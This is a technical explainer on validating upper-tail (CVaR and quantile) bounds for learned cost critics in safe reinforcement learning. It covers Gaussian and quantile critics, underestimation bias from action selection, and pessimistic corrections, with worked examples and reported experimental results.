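# Validating upper-tail bounds on learned cost estimates in safety-critical reinforcement learning

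## What is a learned cost estimate, and what does a bound on its upper tail claim?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which measures harm, and requires the agent to keep it low while still earning reward. Many methods train a neural network, the cost critic, to predict how much cost an action will lead to, and use these predictions, called learned cost estimates, to adjust the agent's behaviour. The estimates may be accurate for ordinary runs but badly wrong for the rare runs in which a great deal of harm occurs. A bound on the upper tail is a claim about those rare runs, for instance that cost will exceed a stated value in at most one run in ten thousand. Such a claim is hard to check even for a system that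 stays the same, and harder for an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns.

### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r and a cost c, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy π, usually a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the episode cost is the sum of the costs along the way:

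C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_(T−1), where T is the number of steps.

The agent should find the policy with the highest expected total reward among all policies whose expected episode cost is at most a limit d. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues motivate the problem with an industrial robot arm that could injure people nearby while it learns to assemble a product. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a suite of simulated test tasks, a robot incurs cost when it enters a hazard area, touches a pillar or moves a fragile vase.

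Consider a warehouse robot that carries goods along aisles where people also work. Each time step that it spends too near a person costs 1, and every other step costs 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so C is a whole number between 0 and 1,000. The operator requires that C exceed 150 in at most 1 of 10,000 episodes:

P(C > 150) ≤ 0.0001.

The robot is invented, but its requirement has a standard form, which engineers call a chance constraint. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents learning algorithms for problems with this kind of constraint.

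### How a cost critic learns

For a given policy, the critic estimates the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ c_t + γ·c_(t+1) + γ²·c_(t+2) + … ], starting from s and a at time t.

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. One could train the critic by waiting for each episode to end and comparing the prediction with what happened. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. As the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains, it updates estimates partly from other learned estimates. After a single step the training procedure forms a target

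y = c + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state that followed and a′ is an action that the policy picks there, and it adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. If the episode ended at that step, the target is c alone.

Suppose the robot passes too near a person, so that c = 1, and the critic predicts a further cost of 20 from the next state. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. If the true further cost is 60, the target is almost 40 too low, and the critic learns that error for the earlier state as well. Observed outcomes correct the error only after training has reached the later steps of such episodes often enough, which may take very long for rare events.

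Discounting causes a separate problem that is easy to overlook. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, train their critics with γ = 0.99 but judge the policies by undiscounted episode cost, and they warn that the two quantities are not interchangeable. The warehouse robot's cost is at most 1 per step, so its discounted sum can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Even a perfectly accurate critic of this kind could therefore fail to show whether an episode's undiscounted cost exceeds the limit of 150. Chow and colleagues leave costs undiscounted in their chance constraint because, in safety applications, a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

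The source of the training data also matters. On-policy data are gathered by the policy under assessment, and off-policy data by any other policy. Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they draw random batches, because reusing steps reduces the amount of interaction with the environment that training needs. Tetteh and Fleming use a buffer of 500,000 steps, or 500 full-length episodes, and the policy keeps changing while the buffer fills. They also draw a quarter of each critic batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost. This trains the critic on more harmful steps, but the frequency of high-cost steps in its training data then matches no policy. The target y refers to the current policy, which picks a′, but the states are ones that earlier policies visited, so the critic has had the least training on states that only the newest policy reaches.

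### Quantiles, CVaR and the tail level

The upper tail of a cost distribution is its rare, highest values. The tail level p fixes how rare: p is the share of worst outcomes under discussion, so that p = 0.0001 means the worst one in ten thousand. The quantile at tail level p, also known as value at risk, is

q(p) = the smallest value z for which P(C > z) ≤ p.

The operator's requirement is therefore the same thing as q(0.0001) ≤ 150. Conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average cost among the worst share p of outcomes:

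CVaR(p) = (1/p) · ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to p.

There is an equivalent form, which Chow and colleagues use because an optimiser can handle it more easily:

CVaR(p) = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/p) · E[max(C − ν, 0)] }.

The quantile q(p) is a value of ν that attains the minimum. Averaging the ten highest costs from 100 test episodes gives an estimate of CVaR(0.1). Chow and colleagues define both measures by a confidence level, so their 0.95 corresponds to p = 0.05, while Tetteh and Fleming state the tail share p directly.

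A tail bound is a claim that cost exceeds a stated value with at most a stated probability, or that CVaR is at most a stated value. The CVaR version is stricter. The operator's requirement limits how often the robot's cost may exceed 150, but not by how much. A robot that has zero cost except in one episode out of 20,000, when it spends all 1,000 steps too near someone, therefore meets the requirement with q(0.0001) = 0. Its CVaR(0.0001) is 500, because half of the worst ten-thousandth of episodes have a cost of 1,000.

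### Why a limit on average cost does not limit the tail

A policy that costs 0 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the other 5% has a mean cost of 5 and a CVaR(0.05) of 100. It meets a limit of 5 on average cost, and so does a policy that costs 200 in 2.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The first never exceeds the warehouse robot's threshold of 150, but the second exceeds it 250 times as often as the operator allows. *SteinGate* (2026) describes how averaging lets a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs.

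Training also treats the two policies the same. A common method penalizes cost and raises the penalty's weight while the estimated mean cost exceeds the limit. Both policies have the same mean cost, so the weight changes in the same way for both.

A limit on average cost also bounds the tail, because costs cannot be negative. If the mean is at most d, then CVaR(p) is at most d/p. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, derive a version of this bound that also allows for critic error. With d = 5 and p = 0.05 the bound is 100, and the 95%/5% policy reaches it exactly. At p = 0.0001 the bound is 50,000, which is uninformative because cost in this task cannot exceed 1,000. To guarantee the operator's requirement from the mean alone, the robot would need to average about 0.015 steps too near a person per episode, or one such step in every 66 episodes, which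 few useful warehouse robots would achieve.

The gap also appears in measured policies. In one simulated task, a robot must push a box to a series of targets among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm reached a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR(0.1) of 204. This tenfold ratio should not be taken as typical, because the figures are averages over three training runs that differed widely, and the robot had learned almost nothing of the task. On a running task, the same algorithm had a mean and a tail cost of zero. A low mean can therefore occur with either a high or a low tail cost, so the tail should be measured separately. These measurements cover the worst tenth of episodes, which are a thousand times more common than the events in the operator's requirement.

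### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

Episodes can differ even under one fixed policy, because people walk into the aisles at different moments and the policy may choose its actions partly at random. This randomness of outcomes is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes it to random rewards, random transitions and the policy's own randomness. More data improves the estimate of this randomness but does not remove it, so even a critic that matched the distribution of C exactly would still output a wide spread. The quantile q(0.0001) is a property of this randomness.

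No critic estimates the cost distribution exactly. Its error is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and imperfect training and can be reduced with better data. This error can have a larger effect on estimates further into the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that if a critic's quantile estimates have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR estimate can be wrong by as much as δ/√p. That is about 4.5 times δ at p = 0.05 and 100 times δ at p = 0.0001. In the second case, a root-mean-square error of two time steps could produce an error of 200 in the robot's CVaR, which is more than the whole allowance. A given critic may do far better than this worst case, but an average measure of accuracy cannot show that it does.

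A popular way to gauge critic error is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) do this with five cost critics in *BCPPO*. They note that disagreement marks predictions that depend heavily on the training data, but is neither the probability of a bad event nor a bound on the error, and that agreement does not certify safety. All five critics learn from the same target y, so an error in y can shift all their estimates together without causing disagreement.

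The remaining source is change in the distribution itself. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separated it from the other two for image classifiers. They called it distributional uncertainty, which arises when a model receives inputs unlike its training data. They argued for the separation because each source calls for a different response, which for distributional uncertainty is to collect data from the new distribution. *SEVI* (2026) reports that when conditions departed from the training data, a standard safety critic for robot manipulation had a balanced accuracy of only 0.66 on one task and 0.58 on another, where guessing would score 0.5. Reinforcement learning also produces its own policy-induced shift during training, because each policy update changes which states the agent visits and what costs it incurs there.

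A tail bound must cover all three. Write q_old for the true quantile under the policy that produced the data, q_new for the true quantile under the policy that will drive the robot, and q_est for the critic's estimate. Then

q_new = q_est + (q_old − q_est) + (q_new − q_old).

The first term is the estimate of outcome randomness, the first bracket is the critic's error, and the last bracket is the effect of the policy change. Suppose the required limit is 150 and the estimate is 110, but the true value is 130 for the old policy and 170 after the update. The estimate seemed to leave a margin of 40, but the robot breaks the requirement. Wider error bars around 110 help only if they allow for the effect of the policy change, which data from the old policy alone do not directly measure.

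### What it means to validate the claim

Validating a tail bound means testing it against outcomes that were not used to produce it. For the warehouse robot, this means fixing the policy and the claim first, then running fresh episodes and counting how often the total, undiscounted cost exceeds 150. The test conditions must also match the conditions of use, because a count from quiet night shifts is weak evidence about a busy afternoon. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise calls for testing uncertainty estimates in the tails where planning will depend on them.

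Tetteh and Fleming's procedure has most of these features. They test the final policy of each training run on 100 new episodes, each with a fresh layout. They also make the policy take its average action at every step instead of drawing one at random, so their results hold for this deterministic version and not necessarily for the randomised one that was trained. One hundred episodes are enough for a rough estimate of CVaR(0.1), but they are nearly useless for checking the operator's requirement. A robot that exceeded 150 in one episode out of 100, a hundred times too often, would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation.

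Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, is useful because of this shortage of observations. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to extrapolate from the high costs that do occur. An extrapolated bound needs validation as much as any other bound.

Costs used to steer training cannot also be used to test the bound. Keswani and colleagues set their penalty weight from the costs of recent episodes rather than the critic's estimate, which sensibly keeps critic errors out of the weight. But the policy keeps changing while those episodes accumulate, so their costs describe a mixture of policies, and training has already responded to them. Even results from fresh episodes apply only to the policy that controlled the robot during the test, and after the next update those episodes are off-policy data.

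## How does a cost critic estimate the upper tail?

A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of future cost for each state and action, rather than only the expected cost, which gives little information about the tail. A quantile or CVaR can then be calculated from that distribution. The two common designs output either a mean and a variance for an assumed Gaussian (bell-curve) shape, or a set of learned quantiles with no assumed shape.

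### The Gaussian critic

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) used the Gaussian design to train simulated cars to turn and merge in traffic. The method needed CVaR for every state and action at every update. Estimating it by simulating many futures would have been too slow, but a short formula gives the CVaR of a Gaussian distribution. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to safety costs. Its algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, trains one network to estimate the mean of the future cost, Q(s, a), and another to estimate its variance, V(s, a).

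The mean follows the temporal-difference rule. The variance has a rule of its own. If s and a determine the cost of the current step and Q is exact, it reduces to

V(s, a) = γ² · ( E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)] ).

The first term is the spread that remains after the next step, and the second is the spread that comes from not knowing which state and action will follow. The tail estimate is then

CVaR(p) = Q(s, a) + k(p) · √V(s, a), with k(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p,

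where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The multiplier k(p) is 0.80 at p = 0.5, 2.06 at p = 0.05 and 3.96 at p = 0.0001. In training, the policy pays a penalty proportional to this CVaR instead of to the mean.

Only Q and V are estimated from data; the multiplier depends entirely on the assumed shape of the cost distribution, which is often wrong for rare harm. The policy from the earlier example costs 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² = 475, so its standard deviation is 21.8. At p = 0.05 the formula gives 5 + 2.06 × 21.8, or about 50, but the true CVaR is 100. More data would not help, because the mean and variance in this calculation are already exact.

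If only the mean Q and variance V are known, the tightest guaranteed bound is CVaR(p) ≤ Q + √V · √((1 − p)/p). The 95%/5% policy reaches this bound at p = 0.05, where the multiplier on √V is 4.36. At p = 0.0001 the multiplier is 100, about 25 times the Gaussian one. The Gaussian estimate can also be too high, so no constant correction can fix it. For the 95%/5% policy at p = 0.5, the Gaussian estimate is 22 and the true value is 10.

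The error could be serious for the warehouse robot. The policy that incurs a cost of 200 in 2.5% of episodes has a standard deviation of 31.2, so its Gaussian CVaR(0.0001) is 129. This is below the operator's limit of 150, but the policy exceeds that limit 250 times as often as the operator allows.

The Gaussian critic can still improve behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested it on a task in which a robot must get past a single hazard to reach a goal, with a cost limit of 15. SAC-Lagrangian, the corresponding algorithm that limits average cost, had a mean cost of 14.3 and a CVaR(0.1) of 141.8 over 300 test episodes. WCSAC, trained at p = 0.1, reduced the CVaR to 14.3, though average return fell from 0.27 to −0.43. Under SAC-Lagrangian, the worst tenth of episodes accounted for about 99% of all cost, so the cost distribution was far from Gaussian. Penalising variance evidently still moved the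 robot away from the hazard, which makes the estimate a useful training signal but doesn't show that it is accurate.

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compares a Gaussian critic with a quantile critic in a toy game. A spy goes on up to 100 missions and leaves traces on each, which count as the cost. In one version, the total cost is a sum of many independent amounts, so it is nearly Gaussian, and the Gaussian critic kept CVaR(0.1) below its limit. In the other version, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions. The distribution of total cost then has two separate peaks, so the Gaussian assumption does not hold. The Gaussian critic exceeded the limit at p = 0.1 and did worse as p became smaller, while the quantile critic met the limit at every level tested.

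The same comparison on two harder robot tasks is more difficult to interpret. With a limit of 25 on CVaR(0.5), the Gaussian version ended at 38 on one task and 63 on the other, and the quantile version at 23 and 20. Yang and colleagues noticed that the Gaussian version's penalty weight had quickly settled at a small value, as it would if an unsafe policy were estimated to be safe. But the Gaussian version also failed at p = 1, where k(p) is zero and only the mean matters, with average costs of 40 and 65. The Gaussian assumption cannot explain that failure, so the estimated mean was probably too low as well. The quantile version also accomplished much less of the task, with a return of 0.6 on the harder of the two, compared with 7.1 for the Gaussian version.

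### The quantile critic

A quantile critic estimates the quantiles at several tail levels and learns each one with an asymmetric loss. Write z for the current estimate of the quantile at tail level p, y for a training target, and e = y − z for the error. The loss is

L(e) = (1 − p) · e if e ≥ 0, and L(e) = p · (−e) if e < 0.

At p = 0.001, an estimate that is 10 too low incurs a loss of 9.99, and one that is 10 too high incurs a loss of 0.01. Raising z slightly reduces the loss on every target above it at the rate 1 − p, and increases the loss on every target below it at the rate p. For a continuous distribution the two effects cancel when

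(1 − p) · P(y > z) = p · P(y < z),

that is, when a share p of the targets lies above z. This is the definition of q(p). In practice, programmers usually round off the corner of the loss at e = 0 to make training smoother, a change known as the Huber loss. Yang and colleagues warn that it may bias the learned distribution, and they leave the size of the bias to later research.

This argument holds for any shape of distribution, but it requires some targets above z. At p = 0.001, only one target in a thousand lies above the true quantile. Keswani and colleagues train on batches of 256 steps. If each step supplied one target, 77% of batches would contain no target above the true quantile, and each of those would push a correct estimate slightly downward. Only the remaining batches could push it back up. The 256 steps also come from different states, so the network has to infer the tail for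 any one state from states that resemble it. The size of a high target hardly matters, since targets of 200 and 1,000 push an estimate of 150 upward with the same force.

Some quantile critics predict quantiles only at fixed levels. Each critic in OQ-SAC, an algorithm by Tetteh and Fleming, predicts 16 quantiles, the most extreme at a tail level of 1/32, or about 0.03. Suppose such a critic has learned all 16 exactly for the policy that costs 200 in 2.5% of episodes. Because 2.5% is less than 1/32, all 16 values are 0, and so is any CVaR calculated from them. The Gaussian critic, though flawed, would give a CVaR(0.05) of 69.

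An implicit quantile network takes the tail level as an additional input instead of using a fixed list of levels. Training draws these levels at random between 0 and 1. Averaging the network's outputs at random levels within the worst share p gives an estimate of CVaR(p). The network can output a quantile at any level, including 0.0001, but only one training draw in a thousand falls within the worst thousandth, so its estimates there are largely extrapolated from milder levels. In the two-peaked spy game, the implicit quantile version's results lay further below the limit as p decreased. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile methods may approximate the finer features of a distribution less well than its mean.

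The targets add a difficulty of their own. They have the form

y = c + γ · Z_u(s′, a′),

where Z_u is the critic's own estimate of the quantile at tail level u for the next state and action. As with a critic of the mean, experience supplies only the cost c of one step, so no target can exceed c plus γ times the highest value that the critic already predicts for the next state. An extreme value has to enter the estimates near the event and travel backwards through them one step at a time.

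A standard result cited by Keswani and colleagues gives reason to expect this to work eventually. For a fixed policy, each exact application of the update reduces the distance between the estimated and true distributions to at most γ times its previous value. An exact application would use every possible next state with its correct probability and store the complete distribution. A network trained on samples does neither, and the policy changes during training. Fitting an extreme value model to the top of the learned distribution is one response to the shortage of high targets, but this also depends on the targets being correct.

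### From quantile error to CVaR error

Keswani and colleagues derive their δ/√p bound on the error of a CVaR estimate in a few steps, which also show when the worst case occurs. Let e(u) be the difference between the true quantile and the estimated quantile at tail level u. Because CVaR is an average of quantiles, its error is an average of quantile errors:

error in CVaR(p) = (1/p) · ∫ e(u) du, with u running from 0 to p.

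The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the integral to √p times the square root of ∫ e(u)² du over the same range. That second integral cannot exceed the integral over all levels from 0 to 1, which is δ², the mean squared quantile error. Therefore

|error in CVaR(p)| ≤ (1/p) · √p · δ = δ/√p.

With δ = 1, the limit is 3.2 at p = 0.1 and 31.6 at p = 0.001. The error equals the limit when the critic is wrong by a constant amount in the worst share p of outcomes and right everywhere else. The 16-quantile critic above has this pattern, because it estimated 0 for a policy that costs 200 in 2.5% of episodes. Its δ is √(0.025 × 200²) = 31.6, and its error in CVaR(0.025) is 31.6/√0.025 = 200. Quantile critics have the least data in the tail, so their errors are likely to be concentrated there.

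The bound is still a reason to limit the estimated CVaR instead of the estimated mean. With a limit of 25, δ = 1 and p = 0.001, limiting the estimated CVaR guarantees a true CVaR of at most 25 + 31.6 = 56.6, while limiting the estimated mean guarantees only (25 + 1)/0.001 = 26,000.

The bound also suggests a safety margin. The true CVaR is guaranteed to stay within a limit β if the estimate stays below β − δ/√p. With β = 25, this is possible at p = 0.1 if δ is below 7.9, but at p = 0.001 δ would have to be below 0.8. Keswani and colleagues leave the margin out of their experiments. They note that calculating δ requires the true cost distribution, which is unknown, and they judge δ to be small because the critic's training loss soon falls to a low value. That inference is weak because the loss compares the critic with targets built from its own predictions, so it can be low when the prediction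 and the target miss the same rare event. The loss is also an average over all levels, and the worst thousandth contributes very little to it.

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic combines an implicit quantile cost critic with several reward critics trained with added random noise. The noise made the cost critic unstable, so that critic was trained without it. The algorithm was compared with five others on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five training runs per task and 30 test episodes. Its mean cost was below the limit on all ten tasks and the lowest on seven, counting one tie at zero with WCSAC. On the hopping-robot task, the mean was 12.5 with a stated spread of 23.4, so some of the results behind that mean must have been far higher. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, every method exceeded the limit.

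These are good results for average cost, but they do not test the tail estimate. The main table contains only mean costs, and the critic used p = 0.5, which covers the worse half of outcomes. At that level, δ/√p is only about 1.4 times δ.

### The tail of an action and the tail of an episode

Even a perfect distributional critic gives only the distribution of discounted future cost after one action in one state. The operator's requirement concerns the total undiscounted cost of an episode, across all the situations in which an episode may begin.

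Suppose that 5% of the warehouse robot's episodes begin with a crowded floor and always have an undiscounted cost of 100, while the rest begin with an empty floor and cost 0. A perfect critic estimates a CVaR of 100 for the crowded floor and 0 for the empty one, at every tail level. The average of these estimates over starting situations is 5, but the CVaR(0.05) of the cost across all episodes is 100. The average of the separate CVaRs can never exceed the CVaR of the combined distribution, and here it is one-twentieth of it.

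WCSAC's formal constraint requires the CVaR to be within the limit in every state the policy visits, which would catch the crowded floor. But Yang and colleagues adjust the penalty weight using the critic's average CVaR over states in the replay buffer. The weight therefore falls whenever that average is below the limit, even if the CVaR exceeds the limit in some states. Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic avoids this particular problem by setting its weight from the realised costs of recent episodes.

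The critic's estimate also excludes cost that the robot has already incurred. A robot that has spent 140 steps too near people, and whose future CVaR is 20, looks safe by this estimate but may well finish with a total cost above 150. One remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state, so that both the policy and the critic can use it.

Discounting hides late harm in a similar way. WCSAC converts an episode limit into a discounted one by assuming that cost accrues evenly, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly correct. For episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the operator's limit of 150 becomes 15. If the robot stays too near a person throughout the last 200 steps, the discounted cost is 0.03 when measured from the start of the episode and 87 when measured from step 800. The undiscounted total of 200 exceeds the operator's limit, but a check at the start would find almost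 no cost.

Finally, the estimate for an action assumes that the current policy makes all later choices. Tang and colleagues explain that one therefore cannot train a critic and then pick the action with the best tail at each step. Doing so changes the policy, so the distribution that the critic learned no longer applies.

### When can training control the episode tail?

Tetteh and Fleming measure the episode tail directly. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR(0.1) over 100 test episodes is at most 25, the usual limit on mean cost. They first tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost, using three tasks in which a robot moves among many hazards. None of the resulting policies was tail-safe, and their tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

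They then tried four ways of tightening the constraint, in 38 training runs:

- a critic that predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and that switches the policy from earning reward to avoiding harm when it cannot
- a state that includes the remaining cost budget, with a penalty once the budget is spent
- a penalty weight that follows the worst of the last ten episodes
- a critic with 32 quantiles, whose CVaR estimate enters the penalty for each action.

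All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew stronger, return approached zero, but CVaR(0.1) stayed above roughly 130 on one task and between 200 and 420 on another. Runs with the quantile critic did no better than those with simpler methods.

OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC) is designed to find safe and rewarding behaviour that a cautious learner might never try. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and its penalty uses the average of the four highest of 16 predicted cost quantiles (p = 0.25). While gathering data, it shifts each action slightly towards high reward and low cost, using optimistic estimates where the critics' predictions differ. The penalty weight is a constant chosen separately for each task.

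On four locomotion tasks, where a simulated body incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming compared OQ-SAC with their own version of the Gaussian WCSAC. The figures are averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d:

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR(0.1) | WCSAC return | WCSAC CVaR(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 2,756 | 0 |
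| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,016 | 179.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run except one on Walker2d, which reached 28.3. Its comparison with WCSAC does not isolate the effect of replacing the Gaussian critic with quantiles, because the penalty weights also differed. The WCSAC tested here used a fixed weight of 5 on every task, whereas the original adapts its weight and OQ-SAC's weights were between 20 and 30. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a tail estimate was not necessary for tail safety. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean of all 16 quantiles, and so ignored the tail, was tail-safe in every run on both tasks. In single runs on the same tasks, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe when it aimed for an average cost of 10 or 5 instead of 25. A version of OQ-SAC without the optimistic shift was also tail-safe in every run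 on these two tasks.

On four tasks with dense hazards, no method was tail-safe. OQ-SAC's CVaR(0.1) ranged from 204 to 468, and its average return never exceeded 5. Tetteh and Fleming connect the difference between tasks to how often a policy produces episodes both safe and rewarding. All 200 HalfCheetah episodes in a further test were within the limit, with a median return of 2,931. On a task where the robot must press buttons, only 7% of episodes were within the limit, though some of these had a high return. On another task, the safe episodes had almost no return.

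Frequent safe episodes are not enough to control the tail. In a single-run test with different numbers of hazards, the policy trained with two hazards stayed within the limit in 94% of episodes, but its CVaR(0.1) was 116 because the other 6% had such high costs. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. None of these settings was tail-safe, so the test does not show where control becomes possible. Across the experiments, at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task with a speed limit, but none did on any navigation task with scattered hazards. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of rare safe episodes from other differences between the two kinds of task.

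## Why are learned costs often too low, and does pessimism turn them into bounds?

The policy uses the cost critic's estimates to choose actions, and an action can have a low estimate either because it is safe or because the critic has underestimated its cost. A policy that prefers low estimates therefore favours underestimated actions, even if the critic is right on average over all actions. Pessimistic methods raise the estimates to compensate.

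### How selection produces underestimates

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose among ten actions, each with a true future cost of 10. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the ten averages about 6.9, because the smallest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.54. If the robot always takes the action with the lowest estimate, its predicted cost averages about 6.9, but its actual cost is 10. With 100 actions the lowest estimate averages 5.0, and with 1,000 it averages 3.5.

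Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name that James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. Researchers in value learning had met the same effect earlier. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, builds its targets from the highest estimated value among the next actions, and Thrun and Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that noise makes such targets too high. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, apply the argument to costs, where the direction reverses. If each estimate carries zero-mean noise ε(a′), then

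E[ min over a′ of { Q(s′, a′) + ε(a′) } ] ≤ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Most safe reinforcement learning algorithms take no explicit minimum, and they strongly push down predicted cost only when it is near or above the limit. The limit still selects for underestimates, because it filters out actions whose predicted cost is too high. Suppose a rewarding action has a true cost of 30, the limit is 25, and the critic's error has a standard deviation of 5. The estimate has a 16% chance of falling below the limit, which happens only when the critic underestimates the cost by more than 5. A policy that searches among many such actions for reward will tend to find those whose estimates fall below the limit.

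Temporal-difference learning then carries the error to earlier states. If selection makes every next-step estimate too low by m, the critic's total bias B settles where B = γ·(B + m), so

B = γ·m / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 per step grows to 9.9. This calculation assumes the same gap at every step. In practice the error is smaller, because new experience corrects some of it. When an agent takes an underestimated action, the costs it incurs push the estimate back up. But the harm has to happen before the estimate is corrected, and an agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets this correction.

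### Heavy-tailed errors

The ten-action example assumes normally distributed errors, so very large errors are extremely rare. Going from 10 candidate actions to 1,000 roughly doubles the gap between the lowest estimate and the truth, from 3.1 to 6.5. Large errors are far more common when the distribution is heavy-tailed. If the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the same increase in actions multiplies the gap by about 4.6.

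Heavy-tailed errors also reduce the benefit of choosing actions with low estimated costs. If true costs and the critic's errors are normally distributed with the same spread, half of any apparent saving is real on average. An action whose estimate is 8 below average has an expected true cost 4 below average. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, an extremely low estimate almost always comes from an extreme error, and the expected true cost of the chosen action returns to the average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso named this failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on language models that learn from an imperfect estimate of reward. They proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high estimated reward with no gain in true value, even under a penalty for departing from the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed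 errors, so they did not find this failure in practice.

Costs differ from rewards when a critic's estimates cannot fall below zero. The critic can then underestimate an action's cost by at most its true value, so very large underestimates occur only for very harmful actions. For example, if nine actions have a true cost of 10 and accurate estimates, while a tenth has a true cost of 200 and an estimate of 5, the most harmful action has the lowest estimate.

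### Measuring and correcting the bias

Gao and colleagues measured underestimation in two existing algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty weight with a feedback controller. They ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and subtracted that average from the critic's estimate. The difference was consistently negative during training on several tasks. This is direct evidence that the critics underestimated costs, but it doesn't establish that selection was the cause. The difference would also be negative if a critic started near zero or lagged behind a policy whose costs were rising.

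Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost near places where the agent has recently incurred real cost. A memory holds unsafe states that the previous policy visited, in compressed form. For each new state, the algorithm finds the ten nearest stored states and computes

c_I = √( Σ 0.001 / (l² + 0.001) ),

where l is the distance to each of the ten. Before normalisation, a state identical to all ten scores 3.2, and a state at a distance of 0.1 from each scores 0.95. The critic's target becomes y = c + β·c_I + γ·Q(s′, a′). The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost observed in sampled episodes and falls when it is above. It also contains a factor γⁿ at the nth update, so with γ = 0.99 this factor alone is below 0.01 after 500 updates. The proof that the critic converges to the true values needs the artificial cost to vanish in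 this way. It also assumes a finite table of estimates, each updated infinitely often, which a neural network is not.

The main experiments covered eight simulated tasks, with six training runs per method, ten million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. MICE had fewer violations than four other algorithms and a similar or higher return. On the four locomotion tasks its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and its estimation bias approached zero. A simpler remedy, taking the higher of two critics' estimates, removed only part of the bias. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the remaining correlation between the two networks.

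They also replaced the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Return fell, and the constant 5 led to more violations than the constant 3. One likely reason is that a constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous actions equally, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Higher estimates seem to help only when they rise more for dangerous actions than for safe ones.

All these measurements concern average cost. To correct the tail, β would have to respond to failures that the sampled episodes seldom contain.

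### Conservative Safety Critics

An earlier method aimed for estimates that are too high from the start. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, studied tasks in which a catastrophic failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and everything else costs 0. The expected undiscounted cost is then the probability of failure, so a true bound on the mean is also a tail bound. Their critic minimises the usual squared error plus an extra term:

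α · ( E[Q(s, a)] for actions from the replay buffer − E[Q(s, a)] for actions from the current policy ).

This term pushes estimates up for actions that the policy favours and down for actions common in the buffer. If the critic could fit every state and action separately, one update would give

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) + α · ( π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 ),

where y(s, a) is the average target and b(a|s) is the action's frequency in the buffer. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the result is never below the target. For a single action it can be. An action that the policy takes 10% of the time, but that makes up 50% of the buffer's actions in that state, ends up 0.8α below its target.

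Single actions matter here because the agent uses the critic to choose among them. It draws 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not that estimate is below a threshold. With independent normal errors, the lowest of 100 estimates would be 2.5 standard deviations too low on average, so this procedure brings back part of the bias that the extra term should remove.

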